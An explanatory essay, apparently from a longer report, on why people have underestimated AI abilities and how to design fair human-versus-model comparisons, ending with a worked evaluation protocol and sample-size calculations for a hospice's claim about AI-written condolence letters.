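People can also keep believing a reassuring claim because it is partly true. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, mention a common argument in the media that AI may match people in some areas but not in "uniquely human" ones such as emotion. They found that AI created more closeness than people did in emotional conversations, but only when participants thought it was human. A journalist who says that people feel less close to a chatbot than to a person may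 therefore be right about people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

### Forecasts with clear questions

Forecasting contests remove most of the vagueness and reward accuracy instead of reassurance. If those two problems explained everything, contest forecasts should have been about right. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI then achieved:

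| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on clear questions, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Turing's explanation fits better, because the language models of 2022 were poor at mathematics and forecasters seem to have expected too little change. The belief that machines need feelings can't be the whole explanation either, since few people think that an algebra problem requires them. The wish to be special also doesn't fit well, because Santoro and Monin's participants already thought that AI shared logic with humans.

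The forecasters weren't skeptical of all new technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Still, four AI results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since a single misjudgment of how fast language models would improve could have caused all four errors.

Some forecasters have learned from such errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers judged the pace of progress more accurately, while superforecasters still underestimated it.

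By 2025, a group that followed AI closely did quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the best results at the end of that year:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
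| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model soon raised some of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's to 24%, but the forecasters still had to predict large gains. They underestimated progress on Cybench most, partly because some didn't extend the existing trend. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

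These forecasters weren't typical. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media account, and half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also had to forecast only a year ahead. Their success shows that people who watch the trend can predict test scores fairly well, but it is little evidence of what the public expects or how well people can forecast over decades.

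### Right at the time, wrong about "never"

Perhaps many of the claims need no psychological explanation, because they correctly described the machines of their day and were wrong only in adding "never". Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Later writers turned this into a claim about all machines. But the physicist Douglas Hartree argued in 1949 that her remark didn't rule out electronic machines that could learn. The machines built or planned in her time had merely seemed unable to learn.

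Turing agreed that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to expect originality from the Engine. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, her remark was wrong even about the Engine, though nobody could have known this from the plans.

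The record of the four abilities partly supports this explanation. Early joke programs were mostly unfunny, chat programs failed to pass for human, and, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, early AI systems couldn't match professional debaters, so people who said at the time that machines couldn't do these things well were right.

This is close to Turing's account, since in both cases people described the machines accurately but generalized too far. But if people had only been describing the machines they saw, the claims should have stopped once the machines improved, and some haven't. In 2026, the survey of the skills stroke specialists will need still used the word "never" about AI and empathy.

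Past failures also don't justify saying "never" without a further belief about why machines must keep failing. Jefferson thought that a real sonnet required emotion and that no mechanism could feel. To someone who believed this, the weak machines of 1949 merely confirmed what had to be true. Hartree, writing about the same generation of machines that year, left open whether a later one could think for itself.

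## How can a test understate a model, or flatter it?

A student who doesn't know the subject can pass an exam by cheating, and one who knows it well can fail because of nerves. Tests of language models can mislead in the same two ways. To guard against this, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone or something can do under good conditions, from performance, what they do on a given test.

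The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and that a machine's failures can mislead as much as its successes.

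Two of Firestone's examples come from research on babies and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But in experiments, babies stared longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They apparently knew that things fall, and dropped their toys because they couldn't control their hands well.

The chimpanzee example had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their throats can't form the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. He failed even when he didn't have to speak, which made it much more likely that the ability itself was missing. Without such a check, anyone could excuse any failure by supposing a hidden ability.

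With language models, researchers mostly worry about undeserved success. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this focus comes from a reasonable wish not to credit machines with too much. Some people have even dismissed the models as a guide to human language, on the grounds that they capture only how people use language and not the knowledge behind it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this dismissal premature.

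### Grammar, nested sentences and scrambled alphabets

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In 2024 Hu and Frank found one in tests of grammar. To learn whether a model knows that "child" takes a singular verb, an evaluator can show it the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. The evaluator can also skip the question and compare how probable the model finds each sentence. Since a language model gives every possible next word a probability, the probability of a whole sentence is a product:

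$$P(\text{Every}) \times P(\text{child} \mid \text{Every}) \times P(\text{has} \mid \text{Every child}) \times P(\text{studied} \mid \text{Every child has})$$

The vertical bar means "given the words so far". Both sentences share the first two factors, so only the last two matter. Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 4% at that point and "have" 0.1%, and gives "studied" the same probability after either. It then gives the correct sentence 40 times the probability of the incorrect one.

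Hu and Frank found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences often revealed knowledge of grammar that didn't show in its answers to a direct question. To answer the question, the model must also judge the two sentences and report its verdict as a number. Millière and Rathkopf agree that this is an auxiliary demand, because it lowers the score and is separate from the ability to keep track of grammar.

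The probabilities don't prove that a model knows the rule, though, since it may only have seen "child has" more often than "child have". Nested sentences are a harder test because the noun nearest a verb can differ in number from the verb's subject. In "The keys that the guard near the doors carries are heavy", the verb "carries" agrees with "guard", although the plural "doors" comes right before it.

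In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult nested sentences. A year later Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

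The examples probably revealed the models' ability rather than taught it, since a handful of examples can hardly teach the grammar of a language. The people tested by Lakretz and colleagues had also practiced, so they knew what the task was, while the models, given no examples, had to guess.

The dispute over scrambled alphabets is harder to settle. In 2024 Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had failed at analogy, but Webb and colleagues replied that the models had failed at counting. People also have to keep track of how many places to move along the new alphabet, but as Millière and Rathkopf note, they can look back at it, so the counting may not hinder them.

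Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that she and Lewis also altered two kinds of puzzle that have no alphabet, number grids and stories. In most cases, people again coped with the changes much better than the models did. Counting letters can't explain those results, so the GPT models of the time probably had a real weakness, even if counting explains part of the gap.

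### Time to think, and newer models

These three results date from 2022 to 2024, when models usually answered at once, which was itself a handicap. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't solve many problems that take a series of steps. It can get around this by writing out intermediate steps, and developers now train "reasoning" models to do so.

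Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that revises its internal state repeatedly before answering. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds, the model's leading answer was "jars". After more rounds it was "glow sticks", which is correct. The model had computed for longer but had learned nothing in between. A wrong answer after little computation is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

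A model can also have an ability that something else in the model interferes with. Researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. It developed a general method, but for a while the answers it had memorized earlier spoiled its results on new sums.

Today's models can reason in steps and run code, so counting letters should no longer be much of an obstacle. They have also become much better at some related puzzles, such as those in ARC, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids and apply it to a new one. Mitchell reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 87.5% of these, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. OpenAI reported a near-perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series that consists of puzzle games.

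To learn how such models reach their answers, Mitchell's group gave o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people simpler grid puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fit the examples but missed the intended idea.

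This suggests that the scores overstated the models' ability, since the models got some grids right without using the idea the puzzle was meant to test. But a model might also apply the right rule and describe it badly. Asking for a description would then be an auxiliary demand, like asking which sentence is better.

### Contests on a computer's terms

In a November 2026 talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that experiments on computers leave out much of what people can do. She said that the tasks have no context and allow only certain kinds of behavior, and that the participants are anonymous and barely use their bodies (reported in Ross, 2026, *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*).

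Crockett gives the example of a common generosity test in which a participant receives $10 and may share it with an anonymous stranger. A model could learn to predict exactly how much people give, but the game captures only a "narrow sliver" of human generosity. It leaves out, for example, a neighbor who cooks for a sick friend every evening for a month.

Most of the contests between people and language models fit this description. Someone good at comforting friends, for example, has to write one message to a stranger they can't see, question or meet again. In effect, people have to work the way a chatbot does, so a model's win shows only that it is better at that kind of work. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Crockett also distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy, and a chatbot's effortless concern would be the thin kind.

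Psychologists don't all draw the same conclusions from this criticism. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies to a related paper by Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri about using AI in place of human research participants. It calls their critique "correct but incomplete" and argues that language models can also make it easier to study more varied groups of people.

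The argument is a good reason not to generalize from a text chat to a hospital bedside. But the text results still matter, because people comfort and persuade each other in writing, and many now turn to chatbots for support. The argument also doesn't show that people would outperform a model in a richer setting, since the model might benefit from context too, such as a patient's records or a memory of earlier conversations. In the two studies in which doctors replied to their own patients and had access to the patients' records, the doctors scored higher in one and the model in the other.

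Firestone, by contrast, recommends placing machine-like constraints on people as one way to make a comparison fair. Firestone wants to know whether people and machines share an ability, and equal constraints help test that. Crockett is interested in how much people can do, and each added constraint hides more of it.

### Rushed doctors, long answers and other people's ratings

A test that suits the claim can still flatter a model if the people tested don't represent the group the claim is about. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers who report that a model beats humans may not say how many people they tested or how expert those people were. They praise studies that recruit many participants and give people and machines the same trials.

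*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), which examines contests in games, argues that no comparison between people and AI can be completely fair. Some are still much fairer than others. For example, the writers who imitated famous authors were trained and had no deadline, while the people who competed with ChatGPT at writing jokes did so on request for a few dollars.

The unpaid forum doctors in the first well-known study of empathy wrote a median of 52 words per answer, compared with 211 for ChatGPT (Quartz, 2026). Someone who types 40 words a minute needs about 80 seconds to write 52 words and more than five minutes to write 211, which is a lot to ask of a doctor with other patients to see.

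Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to the length of its answers. Length probably helped, since a longer answer has more room for sympathy and information, but the two medians can't show how much. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

Whether the extra words make the comparison unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is that doctors are better at expressing empathy, their lack of time hides some of their ability. If the claim is that patients get kinder written answers from doctors than from a machine, the lack of time is part of what the study should measure.

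A weak human baseline doesn't explain every result. Quartz also describes a 2025 study in which thirteen licensed therapists and ChatGPT replied to written couple-therapy scenarios. The 830 participants couldn't reliably tell the replies apart, and they rated ChatGPT's higher for warmth and connection.

In many studies of empathy, the raters weren't the people who needed comfort. Even *In praise of empathic AI* says researchers still need to find out whether recipients feel understood.

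A bystander can judge whether a message sounds caring but not whether it fits the person's life. "You did everything you could" may sound kind to a rater but hurt someone who had stopped visiting their father. Recipients could also be more grateful than bystanders expect, so it isn't clear whether these ratings are too high or too low. The problem hardly affects the persuasion experiments, which measured changes in the participants' own opinions and donations.

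### Answers the model has seen before

Mitchell lists several ways a model can get a high score without having the ability being tested. Its training data may have included the test questions, or similar ones from which it pieced together an answer. It may also use a shortcut, meaning an accidental feature of the questions that gives away the answer.

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could answer when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes of expression that people made without meaning to.

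A model's prior exposure to the test material matters more for some abilities than for others. If a test asks what a character in a story believes and the model has memorized the story and the answer, a correct reply is no evidence that it understands people. But a comforting phrase can help someone even if the model copied it, and a familiar fact can still change a mind. To test originality in humor or fiction, an evaluator has to check that the work is new. The 25 jokes ChatGPT told most often all existed already, so even if an audience loved them, that would not show whether it could invent one.

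### A higher average with fewer great works

Most of the studies compare averages, and a model can have the higher average while people produce nearly all of the best work. Suppose judges score a large number of stories. The AI's stories score half a human standard deviation higher on average but vary only half as much, and both sets of scores follow bell curves. Let 0 be the human average, let one human standard deviation be the unit, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its average. The share of stories that score above 2 is then

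$$\text{Human: } 1 - \Phi(2) \approx 2.3\% \qquad \text{AI: } 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2 - 0.5}{0.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(3) \approx 0.13\%$$

The same calculation works for any other mark:

| Score to beat | Human stories above it | AI stories above it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0 (human average) | 50% | 84% |
| 0.5 (AI average) | 31% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% |

In blind comparisons of one AI story with one human story, the AI story would score higher 67% of the time. Yet among a thousand stories of each kind, about 23 human stories and only one AI story would score above 2. A magazine that accepted only the best stories would therefore still publish mostly human work.

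The AI does better at the bottom of the range. Only 0.13% of its stories score below −1, compared with 16% of the human ones. For a service that answers distressed strangers, avoiding terrible replies may matter more than writing a few wonderful ones. An AI with the same average but a wider spread could be dangerous in that role, and you couldn't tell from the average.

These numbers are made up, but there are reasons to expect a model's scores to vary less than people's. If a model blends many people's attempts at comfort, as Thornton argues in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), it may lose the brilliant replies along with the clumsy ones. In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Ovsyannikova says that AI can respond consistently because it doesn't get tired.

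Some of the results fit this pattern. When patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer, the doctors' and the chatbot's replies to questions about patient education had the same median rating, but the doctors' replies had a higher upper quartile. In the meme experiment, the AI's memes scored highest on average, but people working alone made most of the four funniest. Persuasion seems to be different, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that their best debaters could beat the AI at full speed.

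A model can partly make up for a narrow spread by producing more. In the example, it would have to write about 17 times as many stories as people do to match their number of stories above 2, and about 4,700 times as many to match their number above 3. Someone would also have to find the good ones, which is hard even with jokes.

Small experiments can't show whether people or models produce more of the best work. With 40 stories from each, only about one human story and probably no AI stories would be expected to score above 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

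## How should a claim about human and machine ability be tested?

Suppose a hospice says that no AI can write a condolence letter that bereaved people value as much as a trained volunteer's. An evaluator testing this claim should make most of the decisions before anyone writes a letter. An evaluator who decides later which question counts or which letters to leave out can too easily favor the result they hoped for.

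### Decide what would refute the claim

The hospice could be making an output claim about the letters, a preference claim about who should write them, or a process claim about what the writer feels. Ratings can't test the process claim. The evaluator should ask the hospice which claim it means and write down the answer. Suppose it means the output claim.

"Value" needs a definition too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models with a team of 29 experts. Of these tests, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The paper recommends a precise definition, with separate measures for its parts. A condolence letter might be valuable because it comforts, because it sounds sincere, or because it gets something right about the person who died. The evaluator can ask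 about all three but should choose in advance one question that will decide the result, such as "How much would it mean to you to receive this letter?", answered from 1 to 7.

No experiment can show that two averages are exactly equal, so the evaluator needs a margin, the largest gap that still counts as "as much". Suppose the evaluator and the hospice agree on 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.3 points on the seven-point scale if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that gap, a random volunteer's letter would score higher than a random AI letter about 56% of the time. The margin has to be small compared with differences that people care about. If trained volunteers beat untrained ones by only 0.2 standard deviations, for instance, an AI could pass while being no better than someone without training.

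One success would refute the claim, so evaluators have a reason to keep trying systems until one passes. Suppose ten systems each perform worse than the volunteers by exactly the margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Evaluators should therefore use practice letters to choose one system and give only that system the real test.

The last step before recruiting anyone is to register the plan. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this as good practice. The network connects government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. Its version of preregistration includes approving a draft of the report before work on the model begins, so evaluators have to state in advance what they would conclude from each result.

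### Choose, pay and prepare the volunteers

The claim is about trained volunteers, so the evaluator should recruit people who have finished a hospice's training and write such letters regularly. They should come from several hospices, and each should write only a few letters, or the result will depend on a handful of writers. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* describes an image classification study whose claim of better-than-human performance rested on a single person. It also says that members of the research team shouldn't serve as participants.

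Preparing human participants well is expensive but possible. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in their task's field. It paid each of them to study that field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. They then worked with the same computing power, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. For the condolence letters, the evaluator could pay volunteers for their usual writing time and for an hour or two studying the handbook and some sample letters.

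*TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. The more people attempt a task, the harder that standard is to meet. If attempts follow a bell curve, the better of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. This baseline suits a claim about the best people, but the hospice's claim is about "a trained volunteer", so the average attempt is the right comparison.

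The volunteers must not use AI, or the evaluator may end up comparing one machine's letters with another's. *TasteVal* also forbade using AI to design experiments and interpret results. Having the volunteers write in a supervised room would prevent AI use without blocking copy and paste.

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know who was in it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report what resources the participants had and how their test differed from the AI's. Evaluators who use no human baseline have to explain why. These details are just as useful in tests of other abilities, such as writing condolence letters.

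### Get the model's best work

A model's poor result on one hasty prompt is very weak evidence that only humans can do a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes more thorough ways to find out what a model can do. They include prompts that break up a task, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize each other's work. The protocol cites research in which such methods improved results as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The institute's researchers also start from a baseline, run a pilot study and report methods that didn't help.

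For condolence letters, the evaluator could:

- give the model the handbook and sample letters that the volunteers received, since Millière and Rathkopf argue that a fair comparison needs similar instructions and examples
- tell it to avoid stock phrases and to mention something particular about the person who died
- have it write ten drafts and pick one
- train it further on letters that bereaved people rated highly

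The model or another program must pick the draft. If a bereavement counselor picks it, the test measures what a counselor and a machine can do together.

This tuning should use different cases from the final test. Otherwise the evaluator may find a prompt that happens to suit those cases but fails on others. The international network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five cases for first experiments, then 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. With 87 final cases, this split would mean roughly 200 to 350 for tuning. But the network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so 50 or 60 tuning cases may be enough. It also asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

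A model may fail a test only because it had too little computing time, so AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting scores for a range of computing budgets. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In AISI's set of short hacking challenges, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after processing at least 10 million tokens (fragments of text).

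Extra computing may help less with letters, because a model can't check whether a letter comforts a widow. The institute found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and on a health test every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The evaluator can measure how much extra computing helps with letters by comparing a single draft with the best of 10 and the best of 100 on the practice cases.

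### Use natural and matched conditions

A natural condition shows what bereaved people would receive in practice. A volunteer reads the hospice's notes, phones the family and writes as much as seems right. The model gets the same notes, may send the family questions and chooses its own length. In a matched condition, both work from the same page of facts and write 150 to 250 words. Evaluators don't need to slow the model down, as the persuasion experiments did, because someone who opens a letter doesn't see how long it took to write.

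The hospice's claim is about the letters people get, so the natural condition should decide it. The matched condition helps to explain the result. If the AI does as well as the volunteers only in the natural condition, longer letters may explain its success, but the claim is still wrong. If it does as well only in the matched condition, the volunteers may be learning something on the phone that the model doesn't get from its questions. The claim then survives, and the hospice has learned what its volunteers add. Before drawing either conclusion, the evaluator should test whether the results of the two conditions differ from each other, since a clear result in one and an unclear result in the other can occur by chance.

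The choice of cases matters as much as the conditions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it works with larger numbers. Similarly, letters about grandparents who died peacefully at ninety won't show how a writer handles a suicide, a stillbirth or the death of an estranged father. Hospice records contain few sudden deaths, so testing a claim about bereaved people in general also requires cases from elsewhere. The evaluator should draw cases at random within each kind of loss.

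### Let bereaved people judge

The best judges are the people the letters are for. They should agree beforehand to receive a letter that may come from a person or a machine, and learn afterward which it was. An ethics committee should review the plan, and a counselor may need to read each letter before it goes out. If the counselor holds back a cruel or mistaken letter, it should still be counted and given the lowest possible score. Otherwise the safety check would remove the worst letters from the results.

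Other bereaved people can then read the same letters without names, in the same typeface and in random order. A few questions with obvious answers will show who isn't paying attention. Counselors and members of the public can rate the letters too, and counselors may notice a false promise that comforts a reader now but hurts them later. If the groups disagree, the bereaved readers' ratings decide this claim, because it is about what they value.

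A fixed answer key or a few researchers' opinions can't replace such readers. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026), Ying, Collins and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine well-known AI tests, several of them about matters of judgment such as irony and morality. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than guessing would achieve. The official answer called one remark about an artist "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model could lose points on such a test for judging as most people do.

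Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which is as good as people's, from human-like performance, which also shares their patterns of error and uncertainty. The hospice's claim is only about the level of performance, so an AI letter can refute it even if it reads nothing like a volunteer's.

At the end, the evaluator should ask readers who they think wrote each letter. If they can nearly always tell, the test wasn't blind, and a dislike of machines may have lowered the AI's scores. A separate group can read the same letters with accurate labels for little extra money. If the AI's letters score as well as the volunteers' without labels but worse with them, the output claim is wrong, while the preference claim has some support.

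Recipients may rate a letter highly without acting on that opinion, so the evaluator should also watch what they do. Before revealing who wrote the first letter, the hospice could ask them which writer should send the next one, on the anniversary of the death. Three months later it could ask whether they still have the letter and have reread it. Hackenburg and colleagues set a good example by combining well-prepared experts, an AI under two sets of conditions, real donations and a follow-up months later.

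### Work out how many letters to collect

The test has to show that the AI's letters are not worse than the volunteers' by more than the margin. The number of independent ratings needed for each side is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 310$$

Here $\delta$ is the margin in standard deviations. The value 1.645 gives an AI that is worse than the volunteers by the whole margin at most a 5% chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives an AI that is exactly as good as the volunteers an 80% chance of passing.

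"Independent" means one rating per letter. If only the recipients rate the letters, each side has to write about 310. If ten people read each letter, fewer letters are enough, but the total number of ratings goes up. Ten ratings of one letter tend to resemble each other, because a beautiful letter pleases most readers, so they carry less information than ratings of ten different letters. With $m$ ratings per letter and a correlation of $\rho$ between ratings of the same letter, the evaluator has to multiply the number of ratings by

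$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

That makes 310 × 2.8 = 868 ratings, or 87 letters with ten ratings each. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot study should check, because the answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within letters | Ratings per side | Letters per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 589 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 868 | 87 |
| 0.4 | 1,426 | 143 |

An evaluator who overlooked the correlation would collect only 31 letters per side. If the correlation was 0.2, an AI as good as the volunteers would then have a 44% chance of passing.

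Ten readers per letter is a sensible number if letters cost much more than ratings. The cheapest number of ratings per letter is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a letter}}{\text{cost of a rating}} \times \frac{1 - \rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose a volunteer's letter costs $30 and a five-minute rating costs $1.25, at the $15 an hour that Ying and colleagues paid. The formula then gives 9.8.

These calculations treat every letter as a separate sample, but letters by the same volunteer resemble each other too, which is another reason to recruit many writers. For the analysis, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models, which are statistical models that can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, here the writers, the letters and the readers.

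### What each result would mean

With 87 letters per side, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.13 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. The AI passes the test if the whole interval lies above −0.2. The possible results are:

| AI's average minus the volunteers' (standard deviations) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 0.13 | The claim is wrong, and readers valued the AI's letters more |
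| −0.07 to 0.13 | The claim is wrong, if "as much" means within 0.2 |
| −0.33 to −0.07 | Undecided: the gap may be larger or smaller than 0.2 |
| Below −0.33 | The claim survives for this model under these conditions |

Undecided results will be common if the AI is slightly worse. If its letters are really 0.1 standard deviations behind, it will pass only about a third of the time. After an undecided result, evaluators should plan a larger test with new letters. Adding a few letters at a time until the AI passes would make it too likely to pass by luck.

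Unlike ordinary comparisons, a test of this kind also becomes easier for the AI to pass when readers are careless. If readers click at random, both sides get about the same average. To guard against this, the evaluator can mix in some letters that ought to do badly, such as the text of a printed sympathy card. If readers value those as much as the volunteers' letters, the test doesn't distinguish good letters from bad ones, so a pass is not evidence of the AI's ability.

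### Report the spread, the best letters and the variety

An average doesn't show how good the best letters are or how bad the worst are, so the evaluator should publish each side's full distribution of scores, the average of its top tenth, and the number of its letters that hurt someone. Even if none of the AI's 87 letters hurts anyone, the true rate of hurtful letters could still be as high as 3.4%, or 34 a year at a hospice that writes 1,000.

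Averages can also hide disagreements among readers. Bean and colleagues advise test designers to describe their raters and check whether groups of raters differ. Widows might prefer the AI's letters while parents who have lost a child strongly prefer the volunteers'. The two sets of letters could then have the same average rating, but the hospice would be wrong to treat both groups alike.

To check for sameness, the evaluator can measure how similar in meaning the letters within each side are, as Kumar and colleagues did with comforting messages. The evaluator can also have some readers read five letters from one side in a row, since a family may compare the letters its members received.

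Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the tests they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend studying the failures. If the AI's worst letters all get a name or a date wrong, the cause may be the notes it received, and better notes might fix the errors. Letters that are accurate but cold are a stronger sign that the model lacks the ability.

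### Name the model and set a date for the next test

A result attributed only to "AI", with no model named, will soon mislead someone. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among full papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on.

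Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of ability, or about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies partly on estimated test dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model that the index covers, the gap was only 3.52 points. They don't claim that better models would have changed the papers' conclusions, since nobody has repeated the tests.

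Testing an old model is a problem mainly when the model fails, because its failure is weak evidence that no AI can write such letters. Small handicaps can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine shortcomings, such as an older model or missing tools, each left 95% of a system's ability, together they would leave 63%. They say their assumption that the shortcomings act independently is a simplification.

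A useful report of the result would give the model's exact version, settings and instructions, the month of the test, how many drafts the model's output was chosen from, and who the volunteers and readers were. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for such details. If the claim survives, the evaluator should also say when to test it again, for example in six months or when a clearly better model comes out.

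The hospice can save money on the next test by keeping a set of unused cases and reusing the volunteers' letters, as long as new readers rate those letters alongside the new AI letters. The cases and letters should stay offline, because the next model might be trained on them.

### When money is short

At the prices assumed above, the letters and ratings would cost about $4,800 in total, which is less than the usual objection about cost suggests. The 87 volunteers' letters would cost $2,610, and 870 ratings for each side would cost $2,175. Preparation, staff time and elicitation are extra. Adding the matched condition would roughly double the cost of letters and ratings. If only recipients rated the letters, the test would need letters from 310 volunteers, which would cost $9,300, excluding ratings.

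The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is still an open question which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. Writing down the claim, the margin and the refuting result, naming the model, dating the test and keeping a log are easy choices because they cost almost nothing. The test also needs bereaved readers, because without them it would test a different claim. The public's ratings, the matched condition, the study of variety and the three-month follow-up can wait, but the evaluator should then make no claims about them in the report.

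NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from the US standards agency, says that automated tests can be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but can't meet every objective. Here, another model could reasonably help choose among drafts of the letters during elicitation. Before using it to judge the letters in place of readers, the evaluator would have to compare its ratings with bereaved people's on a representative sample, which requires bereaved readers anyway.

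A smaller test is fine if the evaluator states how little it can show. Doubling the margin to 0.4 standard deviations cuts the sample to a quarter, so 22 letters and about 220 ratings per side are enough, at a cost of about $1,200. But an AI could then pass even if a volunteer's letter beat the AI's 61% of the time. Several hospices could instead follow the same plan and pool their letters.

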